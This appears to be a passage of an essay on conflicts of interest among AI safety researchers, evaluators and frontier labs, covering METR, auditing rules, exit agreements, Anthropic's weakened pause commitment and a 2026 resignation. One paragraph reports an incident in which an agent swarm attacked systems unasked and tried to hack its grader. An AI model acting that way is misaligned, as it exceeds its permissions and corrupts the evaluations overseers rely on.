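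A third reply is that there is not enough other money, but this was more convincing a few years ago. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers gifts from many philanthropists. Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth some $665 million in 2021, and in October 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and the public interest. But little of the foundations' money is meant for technical safety research, and a group that refused all money from AI wealth would often have to do less, which would not much help critics who want more scrutiny of companies.

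Donors could reduce the problem without withdrawing. They could commit funding for several years at a time, so that a critical report does not threaten next year's salaries, and let people with no stake in AI companies choose the recipients. Employees of AI companies may also donate because they want tougher scrutiny. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded an institute to promote AI auditing, told Fortune in January 2026 that its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers who wanted more accountability.

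### Rules for auditors

That month Brundage and his colleagues published "Frontier AI Auditing", a proposal for outside experts to verify developers' claims with deep access to confidential information. It includes rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one, and observe cooling-off periods when people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Current practice meets these rules unevenly:

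| Proposed rule | METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclose financial ties | METR disclosed the free tokens, the absence of payment and the job offer |
| Use standard terms | The terms changed between reviews, and Anthropic chose the evaluator |
| Observe a cooling-off period | METR disclosed the job talks and assigned a second reviewer, but has announced no waiting period |

Disclosure is the easiest of the three because an evaluator can do it alone, whereas standard terms need a law or agreement among companies. The October review and the November assessment show why standard terms matter. Anthropic could veto the October review outright, while the agreement for the November assessment guaranteed METR the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something, a difference readers would miss if they compared only the verdicts.

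A cooling-off period would be hard on such a small field, since it would stop some of the best evaluators from taking some of the best jobs. American accounting law imposes a similar burden. It generally bars a firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. AI evaluators could begin with a narrower rule that bars anyone from discussing a job with a company while assessing it.

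Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The share offering will test its commitment to this standard. A non-profit that accepts a gift of Anthropic shares holds equity until it sells them, and one that relies on such gifts every year depends on the company's fortunes even if it sells them the same day.

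## Safety researchers inside the companies, 2021 to 2026

METR's evaluators have desks at Anthropic but are not its employees. Many other safety researchers have taken jobs at frontier developers, arguing that cautious employees can change what a company does. Critics answer that employees are more likely to adapt to the company than to change it, and that the company meanwhile uses their reputation to attract talent and money.

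### Why join a company you fear

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing former employees, that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* also describes personal slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

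Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why people who feared AI would start a company to build it. He thinks a careful developer can reduce the risk from everyone's models, because rivals can copy its safety techniques and have to match the practices that attract good staff. He calls this a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

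This is plausible, since the best researchers are scarce. But competition for them will spread only the practices that recruits care about. Recruits may well prefer a company that publishes its safety research. They have less reason to prefer one that accepts strict liability for its models, because a large damages award would reduce the value of their shares.

Amodei admits that the plan has a tension, because being in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The evidence for this influence is uncertain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* points out that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators might have written similar documents anyway.

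In 2022, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one community, whose members went to the same parties and might move from a protest group to a coal company. He wrote that the AI safety community worked like that, and asked why its members did not treat AI companies as opponents.

He answered that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies that were sensitive to criticism. OpenAI might slow down, and Facebook, which worried less about safety, might build superintelligence a few years later instead. The companies also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their models. Hostility could end that support and turn ordinary AI researchers against AI safety.

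The strength of this argument depends on how much researchers could reduce the risk in the extra years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in 2040 and a careless one, using the same methods, would run a 20 per cent risk. If each further year of research cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the careless company's risk in 2044 is 12 per cent, and the world is better off with the careful company in 2040. If each year cuts it by 3 points, the careless company's risk in 2044 is 8 per cent, and slowing the careful company was right. Alexander knew this, and noted that a delay of thirty years would look very different from one of four.

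He also considered rules that would let only three big companies do advanced research, provided they did it slowly. He was something of a libertarian and hated the idea, but he would have accepted it. Critics can object to his willingness to tolerate more corporate power in exchange for a lower risk of extinction, but he had not overlooked the issue.

### Carlsmith's doubts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 after nearly seven years to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. His public explanation of the decision contains much of the case against it. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would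 allow Anthropic or its competitors to try to build it.

He joined because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A frontier developer can study the newest models, publish demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, set norms for the industry and make calls for regulation more credible. He judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would seriously harm its own interests. He did not think this judgement settled whether he should work there, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

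Carlsmith took the risk of becoming dependent on Anthropic seriously. He agreed to get the company's approval for writing about his work there, but kept the right to publish his own views on other AI subjects. He still expected informal pressure, and said that losing his public voice would be a strong reason to leave. He also decided to accept shares for the time being, partly because he could give some of the money away.

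One reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that he had argued internally for steps that would cost the company money and had never noticed his shares affecting his judgement. Others pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more than his shares did. If he is right, paying safety staff only in cash would remove a small part of the bias.

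### The case against the founders

In 2025, two long posts on the Effective Altruism Forum attacked Anthropic, which had drawn its staff from that community. One argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the AI race before the company existed. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of Anthropic's founders also helped write a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. GPT-3 then prompted DeepMind to put more resources into large models. The post offered a guess that OpenAI had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and blamed Amodei's circle for much of that.

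The work is documented, but its effect on timing is disputed. According to the post, no other company was prepared to train on text at this scale. But Google had trained a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) by late 2019, and Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion by February 2020, when OpenAI's largest published model had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model, so OpenAI probably accelerated the field. It is much harder to establish that progress would have been delayed by several years without OpenAI.

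The other post argued that nobody should trust Anthropic's leaders unless the company adopts much stronger governance. Its main claims vary in how well the evidence supports them:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei promised not to push the frontier of AI's abilities | Dustin Moskovitz and a former FTX executive, both early investors, understood him that way | Whether he made a promise. Some employees described it as a priority at the time, never a commitment |
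| Anthropic made departing staff sign secret promises not to criticise it | A former employee confirmed it, and a co-founder acknowledged the agreements | Whether the terms were unclear, as the co-founder said of some, or plainly forbade mentioning them |
| Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047 | Unnamed sources, and proposed amendments that would have sent the bill through more committees | The motive. Anthropic said it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety |
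| A co-founder misdescribed New York's RAISE Act as a risk to smaller companies | The bill covered only developers spending over $100 million on computation | Whether he meant to mislead |
| Anthropic quietly weakened its safety policy | Successive versions of the policy | How much the changes mattered |
| The trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors has little real power | The company kept an agreement with its investors private | Almost everything, since outsiders could not read the agreement |

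The claims based on documents are the strongest, while those about motives rely heavily on unnamed sources. Both posts study a developer's conduct in detail and were written by people worried about AI risk. The counts of academic papers did not cover the kind of venue where the posts appeared.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

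That month Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left for Anthropic. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman 2026). His move fits Amodei's account of how hiring is supposed to pressure careless companies. But it also shows a weakness in that account, because OpenAI dissolved Leike's team instead of competing to keep it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of AI's dangers were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to let employees report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, to tolerate open criticism,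 and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account while governments had so little oversight of them. California's SB 53 later gave employees of large developers some of the protection the signatories had asked for.

Anthropic had similar agreements but did not address them publicly until July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, revealed them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company was already removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Anthropic was founded by people who distrusted OpenAI, yet it had repeated one of OpenAI's worst practices, whether through malice or careless use of standard contracts. Alongside its safety framework, Anthropic now publishes a policy against retaliation that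 covers employees who report that the company has broken its own rules (Anthropic, 2026).

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was its main answer to people who asked what would make it stop. As Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, described the company's strategy as building and releasing models only within the limits of this policy.

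Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. The company had already removed or narrowed several smaller commitments:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| When to pause | Pause training if progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (2023) | Delay only if Anthropic's leaders judge that certain conditions hold (2026) |
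| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances so that the company can afford one (2023) | Commitment removed |
| Tests for the next level of danger | Define them before training models at the present level (2023) | Commitment removed (October 2024) |
| Theft of a model by staff | Guard against insiders at the third safety level | Exclude staff with access to systems that process the model (May 2025) |

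Anthropic has changed its 2023 wording on pausing, which PC Gamer quotes. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes the new reasoning, that a pause by one developer while others pressed on "could result in a world that is less safe". It adds that Anthropic will now delay only if two conditions hold at once. TIME reports that Anthropic must be leading the race and the risk of catastrophe must be significant. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

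This reasoning has some basis, since close competition also erodes precautions in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. But Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, took much of the responsibility for it. He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. In an earlier interview, speaking only for himself, he had said that no particular test result would decide whether he paused. He would stop if a model was dangerous enough and showed clear signs of malice. In a doubtful case he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as whether other companies and governments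 would take it seriously or laugh and carry on.

Karnofsky had worried about AI risk for years before he joined Anthropic. His part in the change suggests that safety people inside the company have real influence, since one of them rewrote its most important safety policy, but he used that influence to loosen a constraint. Outsiders can't tell whether he would have reached the same view in his old job.

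In return, the new policy requires regular risk reports and moves towards outside review. METR criticised those reports in the autumn, so the policy did give outsiders something to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had given up too much in exchange. On his reading, it may now release a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has done so first. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. This is a problem for Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, because other companies can follow its retreats as well as its good practices.

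### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He left two months before his shares vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

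According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he did not call it a sham. Researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He added that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

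Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). One of them, Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but also said the company was trying its best.

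Hubinger's reply is the best evidence from these years that a senior employee can say alarming things under his own name. But he described an unsolved scientific problem, while Coxon's complaint was that companies kept going although they knew it was unsolved. An employee has more reason to leave out Coxon's point.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. No memo Coxon wrote inside either company is likely to have had a comparable effect. This counts against the argument for staying, but people listened to him because he had worked at those companies.

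Within a week, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The resignation may have hastened the essay, but the timing alone isn't enough to show it.

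Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments seek agreement with China. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei said that pacing development did not mean halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

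Some readers thought the essay was a smokescreen. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was sincere but that his concern came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also noted that the plan would make rivals adopt checks that Anthropic had already chosen for itself. He preferred tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, and compared a company's resident evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

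A rule that suits Anthropic can still be a good rule, just as a seat-belt law can be good even if it suits a carmaker that already fits seat belts. Karpf makes a better point about who writes the rules. In October, a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thought Anthropic might be the best of the available companies but still not good enough.

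### The break of November 2026

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, about a hundred people gathered outside its San Francisco offices, according to AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). Coxon spoke to the crowd, which wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more powerful AI without people directing the work.

The size of the protest matters less than Nolan's report that some prominent safety advocates, once seen as allies, now considered Anthropic a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people who knew the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

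The Future of Life Institute also condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that builds itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute was co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, which suggests that money from AI investments does not reliably keep critics silent.

Anthropic kept its ties to part of the safety field. METR's team still worked in its offices, and it still employed many safety researchers. Some of the company's opponents wanted it to keep its old promises, while others thought it should never have existed.

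A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. Amodei gave a longer answer on 30 November in the sequel to his September essay. He admitted many mistakes but said the company's record supported the strategy, and that it had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He said stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

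He also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had meanwhile paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

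The pause is evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a company with new shareholders loses sales by holding products back. In February Anthropic had argued that the world might be less safe if it paused alone, but in November it held back its own models. However, the pause covers only release, and the protesters were worried about what models do inside the company before release. Anthropic can also end the pause at any time.

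Amodei's account of risk does not fit the complaint that safety people blame only the model, because he writes that the size of the danger will "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Few critics of corporate power would disagree, but they would ask what happens to those people when they choose badly. None of his five headings is about compensating people harmed by a model.

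### Who speaks and what they ask for

This dissent makes it hard to argue that safety researchers keep quiet about companies, but most of it comes from people who no longer depend on the company they criticise. Eight of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter had left the employer they were writing about. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees signed by name, while all four current ones signed anonymously. The only current employee to sign by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, whose exit agreements were not the cause of the scandal.

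A company's critics are more likely to leave it, which would explain why former employees outnumber current ones, but not why all four current OpenAI employees hid their names. They evidently expected to lose their shares, their jobs or their colleagues' goodwill if they spoke openly. Four people are too few to prove a general rule, and Hubinger's candour two years later is a counterexample. But the pattern is what one would expect if depending on a company discourages people from criticising it.

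Most of the dissenters were also worried about catastrophe. Coxon warned of superintelligence, and the protesters wanted to ban one route to it. The signatories of the 2024 letter mentioned inequality and misinformation. In the forum post about Anthropic's founders, the writer argued that a developer who can't avoid harming people now should not build something larger, and contrasted the founders with Timnit Gebru, who warned about large language models while OpenAI's safety researchers were making them bigger. These were exceptions, and hardly anyone in these disputes demanded a remedy for a worker, patient or artist whom an AI product had already hurt.

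Some of their demands still went beyond preventing harm. When Coxon said that private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence, he was questioning their right to decide, as Lazar and Nelson do. Carlsmith had said much the same in 2025, shortly before he joined one of those companies.
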